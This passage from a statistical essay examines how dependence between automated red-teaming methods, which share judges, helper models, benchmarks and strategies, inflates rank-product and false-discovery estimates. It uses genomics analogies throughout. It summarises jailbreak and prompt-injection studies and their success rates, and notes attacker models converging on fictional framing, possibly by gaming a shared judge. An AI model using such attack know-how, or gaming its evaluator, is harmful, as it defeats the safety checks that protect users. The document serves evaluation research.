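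Cinar and Viechtbauer (2022) give the corresponding variance for Fisher's statistic in *A Comparison of Methods for Gene-Based Testing That Account for Linkage Disequilibrium*. They combine tests of neighbouring genetic variants, which people tend to inherit together. They note that dependence can lower the error rate but usually raises it. If one red-teamer tended to underrate the harmless prompts that another overrated, the correlation would be negative and the estimate would be too cautious. Red-teamers that share a judge or seed data seem more likely to err in the same direction.

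*Uncovering Oncogenic Mechanisms of Tumor Suppressor Genes in Breast Cancer Multi-Omics Data* combined p-values from several comparisons of tumours with normal tissue, but the comparisons depended on each other because they all used the same normal samples. If a gene's reading in those samples was low by chance, the gene would look overactive in every comparison. Because this inflated Fisher's statistic, the researchers used a version that allows for correlation.

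Suppose, as an illustration, that the tumour and normal readings are equally noisy. Half of the noise in each comparison then comes from the shared normal samples, so any two comparisons have a correlation of 0.5. One way to express the loss is the effective number of lists, meaning the number of independent lists that would carry as much information. Based on the variance, it is

K / [1 + (K − 1)ρ]

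With a correlation of 0.5, four comparisons provide as much information as 1.6 independent ones. Adding more comparisons never raises this number above 2, because they all share the same error from the normal samples. Red-teamers would have the same limit if half the variation in their scores for harmless prompts came from one shared judge. Twenty of them would then provide less information than two independent ones.

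Cinar and Viechtbauer review four formulas for the effective number, all based on the pattern of correlations between the tests. Under these formulas, independent tests generally count in full and identical tests count as one, but the results differ for cases in between. For four lists, one of which copies another, they give values from 2.9 to 3.5. The variance formula gives 2.7, which is less than the three distinct lists the team has. The copy doubles the weight of one method's errors, so leaving it out would be better than including it.

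Even the correct variance can hide much of the problem. Suppose that two of the four lists give the same rank to one harmless prompt in ten, chosen at random, and are otherwise unrelated. Their correlation is only 0.1, and the variance of t rises from 4 to 4.2. For nine-tenths of the prompts, the assumed chance is right, and for the remaining tenth, the copied-list formula applies. At t = 20, the overall chance is

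0.9 × 0.0000032 + 0.1 × 0.00018 ≈ 0.000021

That is nearly seven times the assumed chance. A gamma distribution with the correct mean and variance would raise the chance by a factor of only about 1.6. The few prompts that the methods rank identically hardly affect the variance, but they produce most of the extreme values. Two red-teamers could have this dependence if their rankings generally differed but both overrated prompts with one unusual feature.

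Alves and Yu created correlation in a similar way in their simulations. In each of 500,000 runs, they started with a list of nearly evenly spaced p-values and made related lists by swapping randomly chosen pairs of entries. More swaps weakened the correlation between lists, from strong to almost none. Combining methods that assume independence could give inaccurate p-values even when the correlation was weak. Every list had evenly spread p-values, so the error came from the relationship between the lists rather than from any single list.

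### Nine comparisons from six samples

RankProd once used lists that were not independent. Biologists often have treated and untreated samples with no natural way to pair them. The older version compared every treated sample with every untreated one, ranked the genes in each comparison and calculated the rank product over all the lists. *Differential Producibility Analysis (DPA) of Transcriptomic Data with Metabolic Networks* describes this procedure in use. Three treated and three untreated samples gave nine lists.

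Those nine lists come from only six samples. Each comparison shares a sample with four others, so an odd reading in one untreated sample affects three lists. If all the samples are equally noisy, two comparisons that share a sample have a correlation of 0.5, and two that share none have a correlation of 0. The average over all pairs of comparisons is 0.25. The variance formula gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.25) = 3, the number of lists the biologist would have had by pairing each treated sample with a different untreated sample.

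When two comparisons use the same sample, their ranks are generally not independent. For example, a chance low reading for a gene in a shared untreated sample raises the gene's apparent response in both comparisons. Dembélé and Kastner (2014) overlook this in *Fold change rank ordering statistics*, where they propose a related method that also ranks genes in pairwise comparisons of treated and untreated samples. They argue that the ranks are independent because knowing a gene's rank in one comparison doesn't help predict its rank in another.

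Hong and colleagues say that RankProd's all-pairs approach apparently increased the false discovery rate, but they don't say by how much or why. In their 2017 paper on the new version of RankProd, Del Carratore and colleagues call the approach "ad hoc" and say its replacement performs significantly better, but the paper's main text gives no false discovery rates for either version.

The manual's example suggests that the explanation is not just that the software treated the nine lists as independent. Hong and colleagues had three treated and three untreated samples for the 500 plant genes, which gave nine comparisons. In the 2010 edition, one gene had a rank product of 7.99 over these comparisons and a p-value of 0.0001. If the nine lists had been independent, its p-value would have been below 10⁻⁸. The 2026 edition, which calculates p-values for three lists, gives almost the same p-value,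 0.000115, for a gene with a rank product of 8.17.

The old shuffles must therefore have preserved most of the connection between the comparisons. They could have done this by shuffling the genes within each of the six samples and then recalculating the nine comparisons, because comparisons that shared a sample would still share it. Both editions list the same 12 rising and 7 falling genes at a pfp below 5%, so the change of method didn't affect which genes were selected in this example. The example does show that the way the software shuffles the data matters as much as the number of lists, though one small data set can't show that the old approach was safe elsewhere.

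The replacement works in five steps:

1. Take the number of samples in the smaller group as the number of pairs. With three treated and three untreated samples, this is three.
2. Choose how many random pairings to generate. By default, the software squares the number of pairs, which gives nine here, and adds one if the result is even.
3. Draw that many random pairings of treated and untreated samples.
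4. Calculate each gene's rank product separately for every pairing, as if the samples had been paired from the start.
5. Take the median of those rank products, and calculate its p-value as for an experiment with three lists.

Using nine pairings makes the result depend less on which samples happen to go together, but the pairings are not counted as nine experiments when calculating the p-value. This p-value is approximate because a median is not distributed exactly like a single rank product. If each pairing alone gives a valid p-value, the true chance of the median falling at or below a cut-off is at most twice the stated one, because at least half of the individual rank products must also fall there. The true chance will often be lower than the stated one, because a median varies less than a single result.

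A red team could create the same problem by running three attacks and scoring each attack's results with three judges, which gives nine rank lists. Chance variation in an attack's results affects three of the lists, as does each judge's bias. If the team loaded the lists into RankProd as nine paired experiments, the software would not account for the shared attacks and judges. A prompt with a rank product of 8 in a pool of 500 would get a p-value below 10⁻⁸, when 0.0001 might be closer to the truth.

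The team could instead assign each attack a different judge at random, merge the resulting three lists, repeat this several times and take the median. No attack or judge would then count more than once in a merged list. But if the three judges all mistake the same harmless responses for failures, the three lists will share that error however the attacks and judges are paired.

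## How much do automated red-teamers share in practice?

Automated red-teamers sometimes share nearly everything. When Wang and colleagues compared the attacks in OpenRT, they ran every method on the same HarmBench requests. They used DeepSeek-V3.2 for all the methods that needed a helper model to write or revise prompts, and GPT-4o-mini to judge the responses. This setup is good for comparing attacks because little differs besides the attack itself, but it would produce poor lists for a rank product, since one mistake by the judge could move a request up every list.

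A team that assembles its own red-teamers can avoid only some of this sharing. Developers reuse requests, strategies, models and judges from one another's work, and any shared component can make two methods overrate the same harmless prompt.

### Requests and strategies

Studies of automated red-teaming repeatedly use a few public collections of harmful requests. Zhou and colleagues tested AutoRedTeamer on 240 requests from HarmBench, and Dou and Yang used 200 from the same source. Wang and colleagues chose HarmBench partly because the developers of two earlier methods, X-Teaming and ActorAttack, had used it. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) studied an attacker model whose 286 training requests came from AdvBench, an older collection.

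A rank product needs every method to rank the same requests, but sharing requests is risky if developers tuned their methods on them. AutoRedTeamer, for example, tests each new attack on part of HarmBench and revises those that succeed less than 30% of the time. An attack that passes because the judge wrongly counts it as successful on certain requests will probably benefit from the same error when those requests are ranked. If another method went through the same selection with a similar judge, both would rank those requests too high. A team can reduce this risk by ranking requests that nobody used during development.

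Automated red-teamers also share attack strategies. AutoRedTeamer's library starts with four attacks from outside the project, including PAIR and a well-known expert's jailbreak prompt. The program then adds eight more, some of them from published papers, such as the prompt mutations used in Rainbow Teaming. A team that ran PAIR, Rainbow Teaming and AutoRedTeamer would therefore be testing fewer than three separate sets of ideas. The four starting attacks account for much of AutoRedTeamer's success. Against Llama-3.1-70B, it succeeded 75% of the time with only those four and 82% with the full library.

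Xu and colleagues similarly find that most attacks still depend heavily on strategies that people devised, and that the resulting prompts often reuse fixed patterns.

But methods with a common origin can perform very differently. OpenRT includes AutoDAN, AutoDAN-Turbo and AutoDAN-R, which come from overlapping groups of researchers. Against Gemini 3 Pro Preview, they succeeded on 22.5%, 0% and 83% of requests, respectively. A team couldn't have predicted this from the methods' names or origins, so it would have to compare their results request by request.

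### Attackers that narrow as they learn

Wang and colleagues also measured how varied each method's successful prompts against GPT-5.2 were. They converted the prompts to embeddings and averaged the distances between all pairs, so a score near 0 means the prompts are almost identical. The table shows some of the scores alongside the success rates.

| Method | Diversity | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
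| EvoSynth | 0.820 | 99.0% |
| X-Teaming | 0.795 | 75.5% |
| PAIR | 0.787 | 38.5% |
| AutoDAN | 0.599 | 2.0% |
| GPTFuzzer | 0.528 | 11.0% |
| Mousetrap | 0.174 | 97.5% |
| CipherChat | 0.055 | 14.5% |
| Rainbow Teaming | below 0.001 | 0.5% |

The score in the last row may show only that the method almost never worked. HarmBench's standard set has 200 requests, so a success rate of 0.5% is a single success, which leaves no second prompt to compare. Wang and colleagues interpret the score as evidence that the method writes virtually identical prompts.

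These scores measure variety within a method, but a rank product depends on overlap between methods. Two methods that each write varied prompts could still succeed on the same requests, and two that each repeat a single template could have no overlap.

Tava's experiment comes a little closer to measuring overlap. It trained three copies of an attacker model, Qwen2.5-14B, differing only in random seed, against a small defender model that was also learning. By the end, the attackers' first attempts succeeded on 58% to 85% of 26 test requests, up from 4% or less, but the attacks on each request had kept only 61% to 63% of their original spread. Part of the drop came from longer prompts, which tend to have more similar embeddings. Among prompts of similar length, the attacks kept 68% to 72% of their spread. Tava also decided when to stop training after seeing interim results, so the loss of spread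 is less certain than the reported intervals suggest.

All three attackers moved towards the same strategy of presenting the request as fiction or a hypothetical. None of the untrained attackers' 20 successes used it, but 63% of successes in the last three training rounds did. The attackers still differed in the final round, when the strategy accounted for 79% of successes in one run and 32% in another, where a second strategy was almost as common.

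The attackers may have converged on hypothetical framing because it works on that defender. But all three learned from the verdicts of the same judge, the HarmBench classifier, and Tava notes that the classifier's preferences may have contributed. Nobody checked the successes by hand, so the experiment can't show whether the attackers found a real weakness in the defender or just a way to get the classifier to record a success.

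Attackers also concentrate on a narrow range of attacks in prompt injection, where they hide instructions in material that an AI agent will read. In *AUTOPI*, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) report that about 80% of the examples the attacker PIMiner learns from come from two of its seven strategies, and that another attacker, RL-Hammer, tends to settle on one pattern. They classified every attacker's successes by the same list of 34 techniques. Against the model Qwen3.6-35B, their own method succeeded with over 90% of the techniques, and no other attacker succeeded with more than 65%.

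Coverage like this puts a lower limit on overlap. If two attackers each succeeded with 22 of the 34 techniques, they would share at least 10. They could also share all 22 and still rank the requests differently.

### Attacker models and practice targets

Attacker models sometimes drift from the original request. Methods that share a helper may drift in the same way, so the request ranks too high in all their lists. Zhou and colleagues used one model, Mixtral-8x22B, for nearly every part of AutoRedTeamer, so its request writer and strategy chooser could also share a misunderstanding.

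The team can use a different helper for each method, or include methods that don't need one. Xu and colleagues list several such methods, including CipherChat, which encodes the request, and FlipAttack, which rearranges its text. No one seems to have published a measurement of how much more two methods agree when they share a helper.

Sharing the target model is different, because the team wants to find agreement about its real weaknesses. Shared errors arise when methods learned on another model. PAL and DualBreach, for instance, use a surrogate, or stand-in model, to help guide the search. If two methods use the same surrogate, both will favour prompts that defeat it, even if the target handles those prompts safely.

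Vulnerability also depends on the set-up around the model. Dou and Yang found that giving a target access to tools changed which behaviours were vulnerable, rather than raising the risk of all of them. Tools sometimes created new openings and sometimes disrupted the conversation an attack relied on. Methods tuned on text-only chats could therefore agree closely about a tool-using agent and all be wrong in the same way.

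### Judges that make the same mistakes

The evidence about judges is much better. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, compares six judges that recur across jailbreak research, so separately published methods often share a judge. On 330 responses that weren't outright refusals, people disagreed with more than a third of the JailbreakBench judge's flags. The best of the six, JADES, wrongly flagged 3.9% of the unsuccessful jailbreaks. Mu doesn't report how often two judges wrongly flagged the same response.

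Such mistakes can cluster on particular prompts. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) examines an attack that samples many variants of each prompt. On the 20 prompts hardest to break, almost all the successes that the judge Granite recorded were false. They made up about 1.4% of the responses to each prompt.

Suppose that 20 harmless requests in a pool of 200 trigger false alarms at this rate and the other 180 never do. Two methods each collect 100 responses to every request, without sharing results. Each would record at least one false success on about 15 of the 20 requests, and about 11 requests would appear on both lists. If each method's 15 requests were instead drawn at random from the whole pool, the lists would share about one. The judge alone produces a correlation of about 0.74 between the two methods' errors.

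Using a different judge for each method helps only if the judges make different mistakes. In *ShallowDefend* (2026), the verdicts of every pair of safety judges were positively but only moderately correlated. That correlation includes their agreement about real failures, so it can't show how much their errors overlap.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) offers a better clue. People labelled 6,642 responses that one judge, StrongREJECT, had flagged as harmful. Four other judges then assessed the same responses and on average did only slightly better than chance. The paper attributes this to the unusual text that attacks produce and to differences between target models and topics. But StrongREJECT had wrongly flagged every harmless response in the set, and judges whose errors were unrelated to StrongREJECT's should have recognised most of these as harmless. The result therefore suggests that the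 same responses fool several judges. It doesn't give a correlation, because some of the four judges' errors were presumably harmful responses they missed rather than false alarms.

Judges can also share the opposite error and miss successful attacks, which would hide risky prompts instead of adding harmless ones. *The Missing Compliance Class* (2026) found that every judge it tested with 7 to 9 billion parameters under-reported compliance, often labeling it as evasion when the prompt used fiction or the past tense. One such judge could agree with a much stronger one on nearly four fifths of responses and still under-report successful attacks more than twentyfold. A team that replaced one small judge with another might not notice the error, because the new judge would give the same verdicts.

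### Nine judges and two votes

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) provides the most thorough measurement of shared errors. Nine models from seven families each answered 1,000 questions about whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli treated the majority answer of 100 human labellers as correct for each question, then calculated the correlation between each pair of models' errors. These correlations would average about 0 if the models erred independently.

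The average correlation was 0.391. Kohli uses the same formula as for the effective number of lists, K / [1 + (K − 1)ρ], which gives 2.18 effective votes for the nine judges. For a red team, six lists with a correlation of 0.4 would carry as much information as 6 / (1 + 5 × 0.4) = 2 independent lists. A seventh list would raise this only to 2.06, and no number of additional lists with the same correlation would raise it above 2.5.

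All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Unanimity was therefore much weaker evidence that an answer was right than it would have been with independent errors. When all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong 9.1% of the time instead of about 0.02%.

Question difficulty, at least as measured by human disagreement, explains little of the original 0.391 average correlation between models' errors. When Kohli shuffled each model's errors among items on which people had disagreed to a similar degree, the average correlation fell to 0.060.

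Choosing models from different companies didn't help much either. Pairs from the same family had an average correlation only 0.047 higher than other pairs, and the most strongly correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.603. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the average correlation slightly, to 0.456.

Kohli repeated the test on two more sets of language questions and on RewardBench, where a judge picks the better of two responses.

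| Dataset | Mean error correlation | Effective votes | Majority accuracy | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (main test) | 0.391 | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | 0.354 | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 0.328 | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| RewardBench | 0.440 | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% |

Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026) found much the same in *SynthAVE*, where 21 judges, made by giving each of seven models three prompts, checked product details in an online catalogue. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.36, which gives about 2.6 effective votes. Using different models helped more than rewording the prompt. Three models with one prompt each were 91.8% accurate, compared with 89.9% for one model with three prompts.

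In this case, the majority vote did beat every individual judge, and it agreed with the final labels 95% of the time. That figure is somewhat inflated, because the researchers accepted a label without full review whenever the majority agreed with the original one, which covered 89% of the labels. An expert who checked 400 of those found 12 errors, but none among the 100 on which all 21 judges had agreed. Unanimous judges are evidently more reliable on some tasks than on others.

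None of these tasks was red-teaming, and most of the models are now old, so judges of harmful responses might have a higher or lower error correlation. The correlation between two judges also differs from the correlation between two rank lists, because luck and the search also affect each list. If one shared judge accounted for half of the variation in harmless prompts' scores, as in the earlier illustration, six methods would provide as much evidence as about 1.7 independent lists. If each method had its own judge and the judges' errors had a correlation of 0.4, the lists' correlation would be 0.2, and the six methods would provide as much evidence as 3 independent lists. Using separate judges would therefore help substantially, but the team would still have only half the evidence that six lists appear to provide.

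### Different models, different flaws

The case for combining methods is that they find different things, and software security provides good evidence of this. In *HoF-Bench*, Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026) asked ten inexpensive models to find 95 known flaws in eight software projects. Each model searched the relevant files four times. The researchers work for the company whose system had discovered the flaws.

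The best model found 65 flaws in its four attempts. One attempt from each of the four leading models found a combined 68 on average. All the models together found 84 in the version of the test that first gave them a summary of the code. Simecek and colleagues conclude that the flaws the models miss overlap only partly, so a team gains more by switching models than by running its preferred model again.

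The gain from 65 to 68 is modest, though, and the models were far from independent. Of the flaws, 21 were found by all ten models and 11 by none. If the models had found flaws independently, each at its own success rate, fewer than one flaw would be expected in each group. Much of this is probably because some flaws were easier to find than others. Of the 21 that every model found, 18 were in JavaScript or PHP, while nine of the 11 that every model missed were in C.

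Agreement between models harms a rank product only when they agree on false alarms. HoF-Bench can't be used to measure that kind of agreement because all 95 of its items are real flaws, and Simecek and colleagues did not check whether the models' other reports were false. Two models could find quite different real flaws and still raise the same false alarms, for example if both flagged the same harmless line of code.

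### The missing correlation

No one seems to have published the correlation between red-teamers' rankings of harmless prompts, or even between their rankings of a whole benchmark.

Published success rates don't show how many successes two red-teamers share, because they average over requests. Against GPT-5.2, PAIR succeeded on 77 of HarmBench's 200 requests (38.5%) and Crescendo on 65 (32.5%). If their successes were independent, both would succeed on about 25 requests, but the same totals are possible with any overlap from 0 to 65.

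The data for the wider correlation may already exist. OpenRT logs every attempt, including prompts and responses, so anyone with the logs could rank the requests for each method and compare the rankings. Restricting the comparison to harmless requests would be harder, because someone would first have to identify them with a judge whose errors haven't already affected the rankings.

Guessing the correlation between red-teamers is a poor substitute for measuring it, because nothing published rules out either 0.1 or 0.4. Four lists are worth about 3.1 independent ones if the correlation is 0.1 and about 1.8 if it is 0.4.

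## Are the harmless prompts in a list interchangeable?

The rank product's p-values are also valid only if every harmless prompt in a list is equally likely to hold any rank. This condition is about the prompts rather than the red-teamers, so it can fail even when the lists are independent.

Hong and colleagues list three assumptions for RankProd besides independent repeats: only a minority of items have really changed, most of the changes are independent of each other, and measurement variance is about equal for all items. They consider the first two reasonable in biology, but warn that equal variance doesn't always hold. In red-teaming, there is reason to doubt all three.

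### When most of the pool is risky

Ranks only compare prompts with each other, so a risky prompt looks ordinary in a pool full of risky prompts. To see how quickly this happens, suppose that K methods all place the same R risky prompts ahead of the rest of the pool of N, but order those R prompts at random. Let x be a product no larger than R. The expected number of risky prompts with a product of x or less is R × G_K(x)/R^K, while the number expected by chance is N × G_K(x)/N^K. Dividing the second by the first gives roughly the pfp at the top of the merged list:

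(R/N)^(K−1)

Further down the list, the pfp is higher. With three methods, it therefore tends to stay above 0.05 unless fewer than about 22% of the prompts are risky. With four methods, the limit is about 37%. Above these limits, Benjamini–Hochberg at 0.05 finds fewer and fewer risky prompts, even though the methods have separated them perfectly from the harmless ones. Real methods may do somewhat better if they also agree about which risky prompts are the worst.

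In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) show how much the share of risky prompts depends on selection. They called a jailbreak universal if it succeeded more than 75% of the time in at least one of five areas of serious misuse. Against Grok 4.5, 63 of 1,000 randomly assembled jailbreaks were universal, compared with 385 of 500 that experts assembled from the same stock of techniques. If universal jailbreaks count as risky, the formula for three lists gives a pfp of about 0.004 for the random pool and 0.59 for the expert pool. Benjamini–Hochberg would usually return an empty list for the expert pool, even though it contains far more universal jailbreaks.

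Automated searches select prompts too. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, ran a tree search for jailbreaks on 7,826 harmful requests. The search succeeded on 5.0% to 8.8% of them, depending on which of three Claude models was the target. But among attempts that the attacks' own scorers had flagged, a panel of five judge models confirmed 15.5% to 93.8%, depending on the attack and the target. A team that pooled only flagged attempts could easily violate the minority assumption.

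The assumption that harmless prompts are interchangeable can also fail for unselected requests if the target is weak. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests, the model judge rated the persuasion attack successful on all 50 requests against Vicuna, but on only 11 against Llama 2.

Having too many risky prompts makes a team miss real discoveries but doesn't add false ones. However, R can stand for any group that the methods place first, including a harmless one. Suppose a team pads a pool of 500 harmless candidates with 4,500 bland questions about cooking, and all three methods rank the candidates above the cooking questions. The pfp at the top is then about (500/5,000)², or 0.01. Benjamini–Hochberg at 0.05 would flag dozens of candidates, all false discoveries.

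The same problem arises without padding when harmless prompts are defined by a threshold. If the threshold is 10%, a prompt that fails in 8% of runs and one that fails in 0.1% are both harmless, but they are not interchangeable. Suppose 50 of 500 harmless prompts fail 8% of the time, the other 450 fail 0.1% of the time, and each method runs every prompt 20 times. About 41 of the 50 will fail at least once, compared with about 9 of the 450. The 50 will therefore hold nearly all the top places in every list, and with three methods the pfp at the top will again be about 0.01, even though every prompt flagged on that basis would be a false discovery.

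### Noisier prompts reach both ends

Heskes and colleagues call unequal variance the main weakness of the rank product. Weakly active genes have noisier readings, and in red-teaming the noise depends on the prompt's failure rate. If a prompt fails half the time, its measured failure rate over 20 runs has a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points, compared with about 2 for a prompt that fails 1% of the time.

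Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured this kind of noise by sending 876 requests from AdvBench and HarmBench to four small models, 20 times each, varying the temperature and random seed. A judge labelled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests did not get the same label every time. Within each model, requests with higher compliance rates had less stable labels (correlations between −0.47 and −0.70). The noise also varied by topic. For Llama 3.1 8B, 89% of the requests about copyrighted material had fewer than 16 matching labels out of 20, compared with none of the 15 requests about self-harm.

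Judges add noise of their own. Larsen found that when Qwen 2.5 gave five identical responses to each of 154 requests at temperature zero, the judge still gave mixed labels for nine of the requests.

Harmless prompts with the same average score are not interchangeable if the judge is noisier on some than on others. Suppose ten prompts have the same average, but the judge is erratic on two of them. In each list, each erratic prompt independently gets either a very high or a very low score, with equal probability, while the other eight stay close to the average. An erratic prompt ranks first if it scores high and the other erratic prompt scores low, or if both score high and it comes out ahead. This happens with probability 1/4 + 1/8 = 3/8, compared with 1/10 if all ten prompts were interchangeable. An erratic prompt ranks second with probability 1/8, and otherwise ninth or tenth.

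With three independent lists, an erratic prompt has a rank product of 4 or less (as before, without the cube root) with probability 63/512, or about 0.123, while the rank product formula gives 0.013. If the team also made a list of the safest prompts, the erratic ones would be just as likely to reach the top of that list.

For gene data, Hong and colleagues recommend transforming the measurements so that the noise is about the same at every level. This can change the ranking because the measurements are transformed before RankProd takes the differences between treated and untreated samples and ranks them. It doesn't help a red team that ranks prompts by a single score, because any transformation that preserves the order of the scores leaves every rank unchanged. More runs don't help in the example either, because they shrink all the noise in proportion and the erratic prompts still have the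 most extreme scores.

Another approach is to model the differences between prompts. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) treats each attempt as a trial with an unknown success probability and describes the spread of those probabilities with a beta distribution. If each prompt's failure rate is a random draw from one distribution, the prompts are exchangeable within any single list, because each is equally likely to have a high rate. But each prompt has the same rate in every list, so the lists are no longer independent, which the rank product also assumes.

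### Families of similar requests

Rewordings of the same request tend to succeed or fail together, and the standard collections contain many such rewordings. Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Intent Laundering*, compared every pair of requests within AdvBench and within HarmBench. At a similarity threshold of 0.95, more than 45% of AdvBench's 520 requests were nearly identical to at least one other. At 0.85, only about 11% were unique, compared with nearly 94% of an equally large sample of school maths problems. HarmBench had far fewer duplicates, 16% at 0.85, but the matching sample of maths problems had only 3.5%.

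*Exploring Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs through Intent Concealment and Diversion* (2025) counted 24 AdvBench entries about making a bomb and warned that such duplicates may all succeed or all fail on a given model. But the number of duplicates depends heavily on how they are measured. When Larsen removed requests that closely matched another character by character, 491 of AdvBench's 520 remained.

The competition for places that Heskes and colleagues describe partly solves this problem, because it makes large families less likely to reach the final list. If a family of harmless prompts is at the top of every list, the earlier formula applies, with R as the family's size. With three methods, a family that makes up much more than 22% of the pool will therefore rarely reach the final list.

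Competition for places also helps when a family of prompts is really risky. Suppose that 24 rewordings of one risky request take the first 24 places in three lists of 500. Benjamini–Hochberg becomes more lenient as the number of discoveries grows, so these 24 could make it easier for a harmless prompt to pass. But a harmless prompt can rank no higher than 25th, and even one that is 25th in all three lists has a p-value of about 0.004, which is above the 0.0025 cut-off for a 25th discovery.

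Competition is much less effective against small families of harmless prompts. Suppose 500 such prompts form 50 families of ten, and each of three independent methods ranks the families at random but keeps their members together. The chance that the same family comes first in all three lists is 50/50³, or 1 in 2,500. When this happens, Benjamini–Hochberg at 0.05 flags all ten members.

If the 500 prompts were unrelated, the expected number in the top ten of all three lists would be 500 × (10/500)³ = 0.004. With families of ten, the expected number is the same (10 × 1/2,500 = 0.004), but false discoveries occur ten at a time and a tenth as often. If the methods all overrate the same family, as they did the prompts with alarming words, the average is higher than 0.004.

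Other uses of benchmarks have a similar problem. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, found that 38 of its 200 harmful queries were redundant. This redundancy makes confidence intervals too narrow by a factor of about 1.11, though it doesn't bias the average results. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, corrects for families of related prompts by applying the formula for the effective number of lists to the prompts in each family. With families of ten and a correlation of only 0.1, 500 prompts provide about as much information as 263 independent ones.

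### Rare lists full of errors

Kanduri, Mamica and colleagues (2025) show how large these bursts can be in their paper *Beware of counter-intuitive levels of false discoveries in datasets with strong intra-correlations*. They studied DNA methylation, a chemical marking of DNA, in hundreds of thousands of simulated and real datasets. They simulated the data without any real differences or shuffled the group labels, so every finding was false. With Benjamini–Hochberg at 0.05, more than 95% of the datasets had no findings. But when the features were correlated, as many as 20% of the features were false findings in a few datasets.

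The false discovery rate (FDR) was still below 5% because, when there are no real differences, it depends only on how often a dataset gives any findings, not on how many it gives.

Kanduri and colleagues warn that hundreds of findings can all be false. A red team could wrongly assume that a long merged list must contain some real findings. If the pool contains large families, a list of fifty prompts may reflect a single coincidence. The stricter version of Benjamini–Hochberg, which allows for any dependence between tests, made the bursts of false findings rarer and smaller but didn't eliminate them.

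In a metabolite dataset with only about 65 features, up to about 85% of the features were sometimes false findings. Prompts compete for places in each list, which should prevent such a large share of false findings at once in a rank product of three or four lists, but there could still be enough to take a reviewer a week to check.

### P-values that are valid only on average

When prompts differ in their failure rates and noise, a single null distribution for the whole pool describes none of them exactly. At best, the errors balance out across prompts. *False discovery rate control with compound p-values* studies this weaker standard. P-values are compound if, for every cut-off t, the expected number of null items with a p-value of t or less is at most t times the total number of items. Some p-values can then be too small, as long as others are too large.

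Pooling can be worth this loss of precision. One example in the paper tests whether a numeral in a headline attracts more clicks, separately for each of 3,893 online articles. Half of the articles had six headlines or fewer, so shuffling the headlines of a single article could rarely give a small p-value. Benjamini–Hochberg made no discoveries with these p-values, even at a tolerated FDR of 0.5. When each article was compared with the shuffled results of all the articles, the same procedure made 57.

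The guarantee is weaker for compound p-values. If they are independent, the FDR of Benjamini–Hochberg can exceed the tolerated rate q, but it is at most 1.93q. Positive dependence between items is a bigger problem than with ordinary p-values, because the FDR can then grow with the logarithm of the number of items. With 500 items and q = 0.05, the paper's result implies that the FDR can reach at least 12.7%.

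An average guarantee may also fail to protect particular entries. *A Local False Discovery Rate Framework for Compound p-values* (Zhu, Barber and Ignatiadis, 2026) gives an example in which the cut-off for four null hypotheses rises although the evidence about them stays the same. With q at 0.05, the smallest of the four p-values must be 0.0125 or less to pass. Adding four obvious discoveries raises that cut-off to about 0.031. Adding four more nulls with very conservative p-values allows all the other p-values to be halved without breaking the average condition, which raises the effective cut-off to about 0.042.

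A single rank list always meets the average condition when all its prompts are harmless. Exactly k prompts hold the first k places, however different the prompts are, so the values r/N are compound p-values. But multiplying the ranks from several lists can break the condition when the same prompts have an advantage in every list. A prompt with three times the usual chance of reaching the top ten of one list has 27 times the usual chance of reaching it in all three. In the example with two erratic prompts, the expected number of prompts, out of ten, with a product of 4 or less is 0.26, twice the 0.13 that the formula predicts.

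The bound of 1.93q therefore doesn't apply to rank products when the prompts are unlike one another, even if the lists are independent. To justify the p-values, a team would have to compare each prompt only with others like it, for example by shuffling ranks within groups of similar prompts.

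## Can a different null distribution or combination rule repair the estimate?

A different null distribution or combination rule can only partly repair the estimate, because ranks don't show why methods agree. Suppose one method orders 500 harmless prompts at random and three others copy its ranking. The team sees four identical rankings, as it would if four excellent methods had worked separately and each ordered 500 prompts by their true failure rates. A procedure that uses only ranks must give the same answer in both cases. In the first case every discovery would be false, so a procedure that holds the false discovery rate (FDR) to 5% can report any discoveries at most 5% of the time. If the procedure also ignores the prompts' names, it treats every order alike, so it must report no discoveries whenever the four rankings are identical, however good the methods were.

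The same argument applies to lists that agree only in part. If we rename the prompts at random in any four lists, using the same new names in all four, each list on its own is in random order, but the lists agree with each other exactly as much as before. A pool of harmless prompts could produce such lists if the methods shared errors, so a procedure that allows for every kind of dependence must return an empty list in this case too.

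A team that wants any discoveries has to assume some independence or bring in evidence from outside the rankings. Studying the rankings more closely is unlikely to help. *Trade-off between validity and efficiency of merging p-values under arbitrary dependence* (2020) notes that it is often difficult to draw valid conclusions about how p-values depend on each other.

### One list per family

The simplest repair is to group methods that share components into families, keep one list per family and calculate the rank product across families. The families must be independent of each other, but methods within a family can depend on each other in any way.

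Suppose a team has six methods in three families of two. The methods in a family share a judge and a helper model, and the families have nothing in common. In the worst case, the two methods in each family produce identical ranked lists.

Suppose only one prompt in a pool of 500 stands out, and all six methods rank it 24th. If the six lists were independent, its p-value would be about 0.000095 and it would pass Benjamini–Hochberg at 0.05. But if there are only three separate rankings, the true chance of a rank product that low is about 0.0037, or 40 times as high. In a pool of 500 harmless prompts, about 1.9 would then reach this cut-off by chance, compared with the 0.05 expected under independence, and more than 80% of such pools would produce at least one false discovery.

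Keeping one list per family gives the prompt its correct p-value of 0.0037. A prompt now has to rank about 7th in all three lists to pass alone.

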